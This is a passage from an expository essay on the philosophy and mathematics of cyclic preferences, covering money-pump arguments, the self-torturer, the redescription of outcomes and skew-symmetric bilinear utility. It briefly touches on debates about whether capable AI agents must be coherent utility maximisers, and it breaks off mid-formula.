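A longer version could cost him over a million dollars. The dealer makes about a hundred million offers, going round the circle many times, and each offer is a cent cheaper than the one before. If the man always prefers each count in his circle to the next, even when it costs a cent more, the same reasoning leads him to accept the first and most expensive offer, which lets him keep one egg.

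In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a general approach to sequential choice that would protect people with cyclic preferences from the newer money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses a defence with the same aim, called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, if he can, any step that might lead to a result he would not have chosen from the full list of possibilities. The man would never choose one egg minus a cent from a list that included one egg for free, so he refuses to pay.

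Gustafsson replies that the proof just given still shows that refusing is irrational, and he describes a pump that self-regulation cannot block. In terms of eggs, the man owns a ticket that will win him one, three or five eggs with equal probability. Before the draw, the dealer offers to leave him alone for a cent. If he refuses, the dealer will wait for the result and then offer, for two cents, to swap the eggs he has won for the number he prefers to them. The man would accept the swap whatever he had won. Refusing the first offer therefore gives him an equal chance of one, three or five eggs, less two cents, while accepting it gives him the same chances, less one cent. He pays the cent, although he could have kept the ticket for nothing. Self-regulation cannot help because he would have chosen neither of the results he can expect if he had been choosing from the full list.

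Edward McClennen answers such problems with resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute man could decide at the start to keep his egg, refuse every offer and lose nothing. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection, that an agent could consider the whole tree of choices instead of treating each choice as his last.

Gustafsson excludes resolute choice by assuming that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Someone who believes that a past decision can bind him will reject this assumption. But even if plans can bind the man, he can't use his preferences to pick one, because he prefers a plan to get three eggs to a plan to keep one, getting five to getting three, and keeping one to getting five. Resoluteness can stop him wasting money, but he has to choose the plan on some other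 basis.

### Whether he has lost anything

To make money from someone with cyclic preferences, a dealer needs to charge for only one trade in the cycle. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom for free. The agent avoids losing money only if it would not pay to satisfy any of the preferences in the cycle. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers x to y would also prefer some slightly worse version of x to y. Someone with cyclic preferences over eggs who cared about eggs only when the money was equal would violate this assumption. A dealer could keep them swapping eggs indefinitely, but they would never lose money.

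His preferences also have to stay fixed, because a dealer can exploit changing tastes without any cycle. Someone who wants tea every morning and coffee every afternoon, but always forgets that this will change, might pay twice a day to swap one for the other, even though their preferences are transitive at any moment.

The remaining assumption is that the man is worse off by his own standards. In a note to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) doubts that a genuinely incoherent agent should necessarily want to reform by its own standards. She points out elsewhere that the agent welcomed every step. The man lost three cents over three trades, but he considered each trade an improvement even at its price, so it is unclear why he should mind the loss more than he values the improvements.

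He cannot infer from three improvements that the end is better than the beginning, because that inference requires transitivity, which his preferences violate. When he compares the two directly, he prefers the beginning, because at the end he has the same egg and three cents less. So he has a reason to regret the series as a whole. But that reason does not show which preference he should change, since reversing any one of the three would break the circle. It also does not show that any of them was a mistake when considered separately.

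*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) defends cyclic preferences against the money-pump argument. Baumann says a rational person would refuse the deal on realising what was going on. That answers the simple pump, but not the version where the man pays at once, because that man knows everything and still pays. Baumann also argues that if someone has good independent reasons for cyclic preferences, the pump shows at most that a person can be blamelessly and unavoidably irrational.

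This second reply is harder to dismiss, because most people with cyclic preferences will never meet such a dealer. Gustafsson assumes that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He reasons that whether you are rational should not depend on which situation you happen to be in. Baumann could answer that the preferences are reasonable and the situation is unfortunate.

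### Intransitivity without a cycle

These pumps support only acyclicity, so the classic argument does not establish transitivity, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Luce's coffee drinker, for example, is indifferent between cups 0 and 40 and between cups 40 and 80, but prefers cup 0 to cup 80. He might swap cup 0 for cup 40 and cup 40 for cup 80, and then pay to get cup 0 back. But he has no reason to make the first two swaps, so the dealer cannot rely on him to make them.

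If any bonus is enough to break the drinker's indifference, the dealer can still profit by paying him a tenth of a cent for each swap he is indifferent about and charging him a whole cent for the last one. Baumann therefore has a point when he says that anyone who accepts intransitive indifference, as many philosophers do, should not use the money pump as a reason to reject cyclic preferences.

In 2010, Gustafsson proposed another extension, which Mongin describes. It replaces the options with lotteries and applies a dominance principle: one lottery is better than another if its prize is at least as good in every state and better in some state. The coffee drinker's cups can illustrate this if one of three equally likely states determines which cup he gets.

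| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Cup 0 | Cup 80 | Cup 40 |
| Y | Cup 80 | Cup 40 | Cup 0 |
| Z | Cup 40 | Cup 0 | Cup 80 |

The drinker prefers X's prize to Y's in state 1 and is indifferent between their prizes in the other two states, so by the dominance principle he should prefer X to Y. Likewise, he should prefer Y to Z because of state 3, and Z to X because of state 2. His intransitive indifference therefore leads to a strict cycle, which a dealer can exploit. He could reply that all three lotteries give him the same chance of each cup, so he has no reason to prefer any of them, but he would then have to give up the dominance principle.

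Completeness needs a separate argument. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and an orange, and would still have none if the apple were slightly better, so she is not indifferent between them. She might swap her apple for the orange, and then the orange for a slightly worse apple, but as with the coffee drinker, nothing compels her to make these trades.

This gap matters in a dispute about artificial agents. Yudkowsky claims that a large family of "coherence theorems" all point to the conclusion that we can view an agent as having consistent utilities if it never follows a dominated strategy, meaning one that another available strategy would strictly improve on. In one of his examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and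 one orange, so she would have done better not to trade.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem supports such a general claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms about preferences and is not about losses. The "complete class theorem" does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. As long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its choices, this policy never requires it to act against those preferences. Thornley's objection therefore concerns completeness and leaves the case against cycles largely intact. Grace considers the incentives for coherence. An incoherent AI system might reform itself, its designers might correct it, or more coherent competitors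 might outdo it. She does not know how strong these pressures are, and notes that they have not made humans coherent.

### When nothing is best

A simpler argument against cycles, which doesn't involve trading, is that they can leave a person unable to choose. If the man chooses an option only when he prefers no other available option to it, he cannot choose among one, three and five eggs, because for each number he prefers one of the others.

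If an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, every finite set of options includes at least one to which the agent prefers no other. An agent who starts with any option and keeps switching to one they prefer can never return to an option they have left, so they must eventually stop. If their preferences do contain a cycle, then for every option in the cycle there is another in it that they prefer. The coffee drinker's indifference is intransitive, but he can still settle on cup 0, because he prefers no other cup to it.

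The man could adopt a more permissive rule, discussed by Gustafsson, that excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. Applied to one, three and five eggs, the rule allows all three, because each beats an option that the one preferred to it does not beat. It still excludes one egg less a cent, because one egg for free beats both that option and everything it beats. The man can therefore avoid pointless waste, but he still has no way to choose between one, three and five eggs.

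Baumann thinks a man with cyclic preferences over three options should just pick one. A reason to choose something need not be a reason to choose any particular thing, and he would be foolish to go hungry because he could not decide. He could also leave the choice to a suitable lottery. Having no best option does not in itself make anyone irrational, since someone who always wants more eggs and may name any number has no best option either. But her problem comes from an endless list, so a limit on the number of eggs would solve it. The man's difficulty comes from his preferences among only three options.

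His preferences also cause trouble with gambles. Suppose a fair draw with three possible outcomes determines the prizes of two gambles. The first gamble gives him three, five or one eggs in the three outcomes respectively, and the second gives him one, three or five. He prefers the first gamble's prize in every outcome, even though both gambles give him the same chance of each number of eggs. He must therefore either prefer one gamble to another with identical chances or reject the principle that a gamble with a better prize in every outcome is better. Baumann admits that people with cyclic preferences would need to modify this principle.

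In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) include among the penalties of intransitive choice the lack of a best option, money pumps, and the power it gives to whoever decides the order of comparisons. They regard transitivity as a powerful requirement that other considerations, such as effort, can sometimes override. An employer who uses a simple rule to compare candidates may save more time than he loses through occasional circular choices, especially if the rule only reverses the order of candidates who are nearly equal.

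Even a very cautious rule can produce a cycle. Suppose someone compares options on twelve equally important dimensions and prefers one option to another if it ranks higher on at least eleven. Suppose also that there are twelve options, ranked 1, 2, 3, ..., 12 on the first dimension, and that each later ranking moves the top option of the previous one to the bottom, so the second is 2, 3, ..., 12, 1. Each option then ranks above the next on eleven dimensions, and option 12 ranks above option 1 on eleven, so the preferences form a cycle. Yet it is hard to call any single one of these choices unreasonable when it is based on eleven advantages out of twelve.

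Bar-Hillel and Margalit's most convincing example of a reasonable cycle involves three runners who usually beat one another in a circle, as the three dice did. Someone betting on a race between two of them should back the likely winner. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.60, and C beats A with probability 0.65. If she has bet on A against B, a dealer cannot pump money from her by offering to switch her bet to C, because C is not in the race. He could offer to replace B with C and let her bet on C, and she might pay for this because it raises her chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65. But she would pay for nothing further, because no other bet would give her a better chance.

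The example shows that circular choices can be rational, but it is weaker evidence for circular preferences, because the bettor always prefers the higher chance of winning and ranks those chances transitively. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that perhaps only choices are ever intransitive. Sobel (2022) similarly argues in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* that a person's hypothetical pairwise choices can cycle rationally, but that her preferences cannot if they reflect how she actually values the options.

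### Cases in which a cycle seems reasonable

In Baumann's main example, a man called Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. A $2 difference hardly matters to him, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But a $4 difference does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. In Baumann's illustration, each step to a better dish adds 0.3 for taste and subtracts 0.001 for money, while going from saltimbocca back to pizza subtracts 0.6 for taste and adds 0.799 for money. This is an additive-difference model with a sharply curved function for money.

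Baumann argues that rationality requires transitivity only if a person uses a single criterion, or several criteria whose functions are all linear. Someone who compares fruit only by taste and still prefers banana to apple, apple to peach and peach to banana is irrational, because nothing explains the circle. Fred's circle is explained by his having two reasonable criteria, one of which isn't linear. By this test, the man with the eggs is irrational if he cares only about the number of eggs, and he can be rational only if luck counts as a second criterion.

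Fred's way of counting money is open to criticism. In Baumann's numbers, a $4 difference matters 799 times as much as a $2 difference, but Fred spends the same extra $4 whether he moves from pizza to saltimbocca in one step or two. If he ignores each $2 because it is small, he overlooks that small amounts add up. Baumann answers that nobody can measure how desirable an option is in isolation, so Fred has no fixed value for $4 that his comparisons could get wrong. The disagreement is therefore about whether comparisons are based on existing values or values are derived from comparisons.

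In 1990 Warren Quinn described a case where the individual preferences are harder to criticise. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings.

At setting 0, the self-torturer prefers to move to setting 1, because he would feel no different and be $10,000 richer. He has the same reason to move from setting 1 to setting 2, and that reason is just as strong at 500 or 999. If he acts on it every week, he reaches setting 1,000 with $10 million and in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before but the first to the last, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 options. He ends up with an option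 he likes less than the one he started with, even though no one has exploited him.

Looking ahead doesn't reliably help him. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings if they are less than 100 apart, and otherwise the lower. By backward induction, he would stop at 900 if he got there, because going on would take him to 1,000. For the same reason he would stop at 800 rather than continue to 900, and so on down to 0, so he never switches the device on. If his limit were 99 settings instead of 100, the stopping points would be 901, 802 and so on down to 10, where he would stop with $100,000. How much he earns depends on the remainder when 1,000 is divided by his limit, which has nothing to do with how he feels about pain or money.

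Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though he will then prefer to go one setting further. This is another form of resolute choice. It is better justified here than in the egg case, because many moderate settings offer a lot of money for little pain, and planning to stop at any of them is clearly better than ending up at 1,000.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argued in 2012 that, besides having preferences between settings, the man has the goal of living a life reasonably free of pain. This goal is vague, so no single turn of the dial would defeat it. On their view, he is irrational if he never stops, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular setting. He can fail over the whole series without making any single irrational choice. Gustafsson disagrees, arguing that if any series of choices is irrational, and the agent's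 beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in the series must be irrational.

Others deny that each step is harmless. Suppose the pain at every setting had a definite cost in dollars. The man would give up $10 million to return from 1,000 to 0, so the thousand steps together must cost more than $10 million. At least one of them must therefore cost more than the $10,000 he receives for it. If the pain at setting n cost 20n² dollars, he should stop at 250, because the step from 249 to 250 would cost $9,980 and the next $10,020. His preferences would be transitive, but he would have to refuse $10,000 to avoid a change he could not feel.

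Gustafsson uses a similar example, about sugar in coffee, to suggest that people can detect such differences indirectly. The man cannot distinguish setting 250 from 251, but a lower setting may feel different from 251 and not from 250. If so, he has evidence that 250 and 251 differ in a way he can notice. But to conclude that the difference is worth $10,020, he would also have to accept that his pain has a total badness that he can divide among the steps, which a defender of his cyclic preferences denies.

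Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have described similar sequences, called spectrum cases, that concern which outcomes are better instead of what someone prefers. One sequence begins with three days of severe torture. Pain that is slightly less intense but lasts much longer seems worse. Repeating this step often enough leads to an extremely long-lasting hangnail. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, but the hangnail seems better than the torture. Anyone who wants a transitive ranking must accept either that some slightly milder pain is not worse than the pain before it, however much longer it lasts, or that a long enough hangnail is worse than torture. Temkin explains the cycle by arguing that the factors relevant to a comparison, or their importance, can vary from one pair of outcomes to another.

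A cycle of preferences need not imply a cycle of value. John Broome holds that "better than", like other comparatives, is necessarily transitive. Andreou (2019) argues in *Better than* that we can still assume "better than" is acyclic even if rational preferences can cycle. If she is right, the man with the dial could rationally prefer each setting to the one before even though the settings do not keep getting better.

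## Removing a cycle by describing the options more finely

Some defenders of transitivity accept that a person who chooses in a circle may be reasonable, but deny that his preferences form a cycle. They think the cycle appears only because his options are described too coarsely. The standard example, from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), is a man called Maurice. He chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home instead. He considers choosing Rome over the mountains cultured rather than cowardly.

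If the options are home (H), Rome (R) and mountaineering (M), then H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H, and no utility function fits. Maurice can reply that "staying at home" covers two different outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, writes them as Hᵣ, staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and Hₘ, staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Maurice's ranking is then

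Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and a utility function fits it easily.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 1 |

In each of his three choices, Maurice takes the outcome with the higher number. His preferences now form a ranking instead of a cycle, with one version of home at the top and the other at the bottom.

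### Choices that depend on the menu

Good manners can also make people's choices depend on the menu. In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when two are left in the basket but takes nothing when only one is left. She seems to break the usual rule that if you choose an option from a larger menu, you also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it. But taking the last apple is rude, so it can be treated as a different option from taking one of two. If taking the last apple has a utility of 0, taking nothing has 1 and taking one of two apples has 2, she always chooses the option she likes best.

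Politeness of the kind Sen describes can also produce a cycle, as in a case from Mamou. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness you take the small apple over the big one. The four numbers that fitted Maurice's preferences also fit yours, with the big apple in the place of home. This redescription is easier to accept than Maurice's, because your two ways of taking the big apple differ in what your friend gets to eat, while his two ways of staying at home differ only in what he turned down.

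Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. For example, an observer who knew nothing about table manners would think the dinner guest was confused.

A menu can also carry information. In an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak, then switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He detests both, but he thinks a kitchen that offers them can probably cook a good steak. His greater confidence in the steak explains the switch, so we don't need to suppose that his tastes changed or treat "steak when there are snails" as a separate outcome.

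### If every difference counts

The trouble with redescription is that it works on any behaviour at all. Let (x, S) be the outcome of taking option x from menu S, and let

u(x, S) = 1 if the agent takes x from S, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the agent does, it maximises this function. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity no longer constrains anyone.

If each option counts as a different outcome in each pair, transitivity no longer excludes any pattern of choices, though it ordinarily excludes almost all of them. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose one option from every pair. Only about 3.6 million of these, or one in ten million, are ordinarily transitive, one for each way of ranking the ten options.

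A commenter on Price's post described the orthodox economist's view as being that everybody is maximising something as long as they are choosing. That may be true, but a function that only copies past choices can't predict what an agent will choose from a new menu. Describing Maurice's options in terms of his fear of cowardice does give a prediction. If he can choose among home, Rome and mountaineering, staying at home still means turning down the mountains, so its utility is 1 and he should go to Rome. The label "home when the only alternative is mountaineering" gives no prediction for that case.

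The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar worry in 2019 about the claim that sufficiently capable artificial agents will act as coherent maximisers of utility. An agent that pays to go round in a circle may be coherent if its preferences are over whole histories of the world, not just momentary states, because it may prefer the history in which it goes round and pays. Ngo pointed out that no coherence theorem requires utility to depend on states instead of histories, so calling the agent incoherent requires a separate argument that it cares only about states. Even then, an agent that is indifferent among all states could behave in any way without being incoherent, and an analyst who excludes agents that are indifferent too often has to decide how often that is.

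### Differences worth caring about

Broome answers that two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A second version of his principle allows any distinction but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Maurice's preferences are transitive if staying at home instead of going mountaineering really is cowardly, because Hᵣ is then better than Hₘ. Otherwise, he has no good reason to distinguish the two, and his preferences are cyclic.

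This restriction requires a judgment about what is worth caring about, and Broome thinks decision theorists cannot avoid making one. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he considers a view derived from David Hume, that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Someone who holds this view cannot accept Broome's restriction, because it counts a single preference, the one between Hᵣ and Hₘ, as irrational. Without the restriction, she has to allow every pattern of choice. Broome concludes that she must either accept this or give up the view.

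Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, objects that it is unclear which differences justify splitting an outcome in two. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having just turned down real ones. Herb, an investor, picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split Maurice's outcome, Filipović asks why Herb's feeling is not a good enough reason to split his.

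Herb is a weaker example than he first appears. Filipović stipulates that Herb's only objective is a higher return, and Fiat shares pay the same return whatever else he could have bought. The two Fiat outcomes are therefore equally good by Herb's own standard, without anyone else having to judge his feelings. The case is difficult only if Herb also wants to avoid the feeling for its own sake.

In 1996 James Dreier proposed a test that relies on the agent's own attitudes. Maurice's new ranking puts Hᵣ above M, so he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to going mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, but he can imagine it. If he would still rather go mountaineering, the redescription fails. Transitivity therefore continues to rule out some preferences. Filipović replies that Herb could easily pass this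 test too, and that Herb's choices would look just as circular afterwards.

Mamou thinks Broome is looking to the wrong theory for an answer. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say that three outcomes are enough or that he needs four, but not both, and once he has chosen, he can use the theory to check whether his preferences are transitive. Mamou leaves the choice of description to a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out. Requiring a single description stops Maurice from switching whenever it suits him, but Herb can still settle on the one that makes him consistent.

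The finer description doesn't protect Maurice from a money pump either. Suppose each unit of utility in his table is worth a dollar to him, and he starts with a mountaineering trip. He will pay up to a dollar to go to Rome instead, and then up to another dollar to stay at home. If the dealer then offers him the mountaineering trip again, staying at home would be cowardly, so its utility drops from 4 to 1, and he will pay up to a third dollar to go mountaineering. He ends up with the trip he started with and is up to three dollars poorer, even though his preferences over the four outcomes are transitive.

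The proof that the egg buyer who avoids thirteen is safe from money pumps doesn't apply here, because it covers only changes that the agent agrees to. Maurice loses three units of utility as soon as the dealer makes the offer, so he would do better to pay the dealer up to three dollars not to make it, unless he also thought paying was cowardly. Broome compares this scheme to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, which would not show that Maurice was irrational. Filipović answers that the dealer uses no knowledge that Maurice lacks, and that if money pumps justify a requirement of rationality, following it should protect people from this kind of trade. Broome may be right about Maurice, but Filipović's objection still means that anyone who defends transitivity by redescribing the options needs a reason other than money pumps for requiring it.

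Filipović prefers not to describe the options more finely. He identifies an option by what a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then a single option, and Maurice's preferences are both cyclic and reasonable. Filipović must therefore give up the claim that transitivity is required of everyone in every situation. Maurice could still decide where to go by taking the first option he finds acceptable.

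*Rational choice* proposes another weaker requirement, that people avoid results they would not have chosen from the full list of options. This is much like the self-regulation used to resist money pumps. It excludes some behaviour, but it doesn't include the rule about larger and smaller menus that Sen's dinner guest breaks.

### Superstitions about holdings and about choices

The egg buyer's options don't need to be described more finely. Her dislike of having thirteen eggs may be silly, but it is about what she has, whichever other carton she turned down, so a single utility of 10.5 for thirteen eggs is right in every comparison.

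The man who thinks a difference of four is unlucky dislikes something about the choice. To give him a utility function, we have to include the carton he leaves behind. If he takes n eggs and leaves m, let

v(n, m) = n − 4.5 if n − m = 4, and v(n, m) = n otherwise.

Taking five eggs over three has a utility of 5, but taking five over one has a utility of only 0.5, so he takes one egg instead. He still takes three over one and five over three. "Five eggs" is now two outcomes, just as "staying at home" was for Maurice.

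If all three cartons are on the table, his choice depends on what he fears. If he thinks five eggs are unlucky whenever he leaves behind a carton of one, even when there is also a carton of three, then the five have a utility of 0.5 and he takes the three. If he thinks the carton of three removes the bad luck, he takes the five. His choices between pairs of cartons don't show which he believes, and the formula doesn't settle it until he says which cases it should cover.

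How Broome's restriction applies to him depends on why he avoids the larger carton. If he believes that taking it will cause an accident, the outcome is five eggs with some chance of an accident, and it is rational to care about accidents. Any mistake is in his belief. If he expects no bad consequences and just dislikes differences of four, Broome has to decide whether that dislike could be reasonable. A strict judge would say no and call his preferences cyclic. The egg buyer's preferences would still be transitive, even if the same judge found her dislike of thirteen just as unreasonable.

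### Thirteen eggs in two boxes

Even a feature of someone's holdings can depend on how she counts them. Suppose the egg buyer values thirteen eggs at 10.5 when they come in one box and at 13 when they are split into boxes of six and seven. Yet she insists that packaging makes no difference to her, and she lets anyone repack her eggs for free.

A dealer can exploit this. She starts with the single box of thirteen and, with a dollar worth one unit of utility, will pay up to $1.50 to swap it for a dozen. She will then pay up to $1 to swap the dozen for a six and a seven. The dealer tips all the eggs into one box, and she doesn't object. She has thirteen eggs in one box again and is up to $2.50 poorer. Her preferences are intransitive:

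six and seven ≻ twelve ≻ thirteen ∼ six and seven.

She can make her preferences consistent by deciding exactly what she dislikes. If she dislikes a total of thirteen, then six in one box and seven in another are as bad as thirteen in one box. If she dislikes only having thirteen in the same box, she can subtract 2.5 from an option's value for each box that holds thirteen.

| Eggs | Dislikes a total of thirteen | Dislikes a box of thirteen |
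|---|---|---|
| 13 in one box | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 and 7 | 10.5 | 13 |
| 13 and 13 | 26 | 21 |
| 12 and 14 | 26 | 26 |

Both columns are utility functions, and the dealer can't profit from her under either. If she dislikes the total, she won't pay to swap a dozen for a six and a seven. If she dislikes the box, she won't let the dealer repack her eggs unless the dealer pays her at least $2.50. She could repack them herself, so if she has a spare box and a free minute, she has almost no reason to avoid the box she dislikes.

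Treating the two packings as different outcomes is less suspicious than splitting Maurice's stay at home into separate outcomes. The dealer can hand over either packing whatever else is on offer, so they count as separate options even on Filipović's coarser description. A commenter on Price's post prefers pineapple to pepperoni but thinks it evil to put pineapple on pizza. Here too the options are separate, since a bowl of pineapple and a pineapple pizza are different foods.

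The same outcomes can also be described in different ways. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. These answers are usually considered inconsistent, since 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 alive. Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about the numbers of lives and deaths.

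The buyer might also learn less from "thirteen eggs" than from "six and seven". In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Mamou describes, the value of a vague description is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she dislikes boxes of thirteen, so that she values one at 10.5 but a six and a seven at 13, and thinks there is an 80% chance that "thirteen eggs" means a single box. The offer of "thirteen eggs" is then worth 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 13 = 11 to her, so she prefers a definite six and seven. Once she has seen how the eggs are packed, though, she cannot value the same packing differently under the two descriptions.

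Packaging can also matter for ordinary reasons. Suppose the buyer needs six eggs for a cake. She has a 10% chance of dropping each box she carries, independently of the other, and dropping a box breaks every egg in it. On average, 11.7 of the thirteen eggs survive whether she carries them in one box or two. But she can bake the cake 90% of the time with one box and 99% of the time with boxes of six and seven, so she has a good reason to prefer two boxes even if she isn't superstitious about thirteen.

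## Mathematical models that allow cycles

An analyst can model a cycle by scoring options in pairs, without splitting them to make the cycle disappear. Instead of a function u(x) of one option, she uses a function φ(x, y) of two, which is positive when the agent prefers x to y, negative when he prefers y to x, and zero when he is indifferent. Tversky's additive-difference model has this form, with φ(x, y) as the sum of x's advantages and disadvantages relative to y.

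For the man who thinks a difference of four eggs is unlucky, suppose that

φ(3, 1) = 1, φ(1, 5) = 2 and φ(5, 3) = 3.

All three numbers are positive, so he prefers three eggs to one, one to five, and five to three. Swapping the two options changes the sign, so φ(1, 3) = −1. There is no contradiction, because three eggs need not have the same value in every comparison.

An analyst can reproduce any complete preference by setting φ to 1, 0 or −1, so the sizes 1, 2 and 3 mean nothing while the man chooses only among numbers of eggs he is sure to get. As with ordinary utility, the sizes become meaningful once he also chooses among gambles.

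### Utility for pairs of gambles

The main theory that allows cycles is skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, credits Germain Kreweras with suggesting the idea in 1961. Fishburn gave it a set of axioms in 1982.

Skew symmetry means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q) for any two gambles p and q. Bilinearity means that φ is linear in the probabilities of each gamble. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, it follows that

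φ(p, q) = the sum of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y) over all outcomes x and y.

This is the average value of φ when separate draws decide the two gambles. Suppose the man can choose between three eggs for certain and a gamble that gives five eggs with probability t and one egg otherwise. The gamble's score against the three eggs is 3t − (1 − t), which is zero when t is 1/4. He should take the gamble if t is above 1/4 and refuse it if t is below 1/4. An experimenter who found this turning point would know that φ(5, 3) is three times φ(3, 1).

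Fishburn's axioms are as follows.

1. Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
2. Convexity: if he prefers p to both q and r, he prefers it to every mixture of them. The same holds if he prefers both to p, or is indifferent between p and each of them.
3. Symmetry: suppose he prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and finds q exactly as good as an even mixture of p and r. If some other mixture of p and r is as good as an even mixture of p and q, this indifference still holds when p and r change places throughout.

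An SSB function represents a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all three conditions. The function is unique except for its unit, so multiplying every value by ten leaves the represented preference unchanged. Unlike von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, it has a fixed zero, which marks indifference.

Symmetry is the hardest of the three to justify. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, quote Fishburn as "a bit uncertain" whether it is a convention or a testable hypothesis. They also give an example of an agent who prefers one gamble to another only if the first gives more than a 2/3 chance of a prize and the second less than 1/3. She is indifferent between chances of 80% and 50%, and between 50% and 20%, but prefers 80% to 20%. Her preferences satisfy Brandl and Brandt's versions of continuity and convexity, but not symmetry.

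Transitivity and independence are both missing from Fishburn's list. Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), which holds exactly when

φ(p, q) + φ(q, r) + φ(r, p) = 0

for every three gambles. To see why, fix any gamble r and let u(p) = φ(p, r). The equation then gives φ(p, q) = −φ(q, r) − φ(r, p) = u(p) − u(q). For the man with the eggs, the sum round the circle is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so no such u exists. Karlström and Persson (2026), in *Information Geometry of Bounded Rationality*, make a related split in a model of choice probabilities, separating ordinary utility from a "co-utility" that circulates.

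SSB utility is also useful for preferences that contain no cycle but violate independence. Fishburn describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which most of 95 respondents preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so anyone whose preferences satisfy independence must choose the same way both times.

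An SSB function can fit both answers. Let φ be 1 for $4,000 against $3,000, 5 for $3,000 against nothing, and 8 for $4,000 against nothing. In the first choice, the certain $3,000 scores 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so the respondent takes it. In the second, the chance of $3,000 scores

0.25 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.75 × 0.2 × 8 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 = −0.25,

so she takes the chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the 8 would have to be 5 + 1 = 6. The second score would then be 0.05, a quarter of the first, and she would choose $3,000 both times.

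These preferences are transitive. Fishburn proved that adding transitivity to his axioms gives weighted linear utility, in which p is preferred to q when u(p)w(q) > u(q)w(p). Both u and w are averaged over outcomes, as in expected utility. The respondent's preferences fit this formula if u is 0, 5 and 8 for nothing, $3,000 and $4,000, and w is 1, 0.75 and 1 for the same outcomes. Because w is positive, the respondent in effect ranks gambles by u/w. If w were the same for every outcome, this would be expected utility.

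Cycles among gambles can arise even when the agent ranks the prizes themselves in the ordinary way, as with the broker who wants the portfolio most likely to earn more. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, showed that an SSB function represents such a preference. The function equals 1 when the first return is higher and −1 when it is lower, however large the difference.

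The cycle among the three portfolios does not depend on ignoring the size of the difference altogether. Suppose that a difference of d million dollars counts as d to the power k. Setting k = 0 gives the most probable winner, and k = 1 gives the expected return. With the returns and probabilities given earlier, the scores are

- likely against sure: (2 − 2ᵏ)/3
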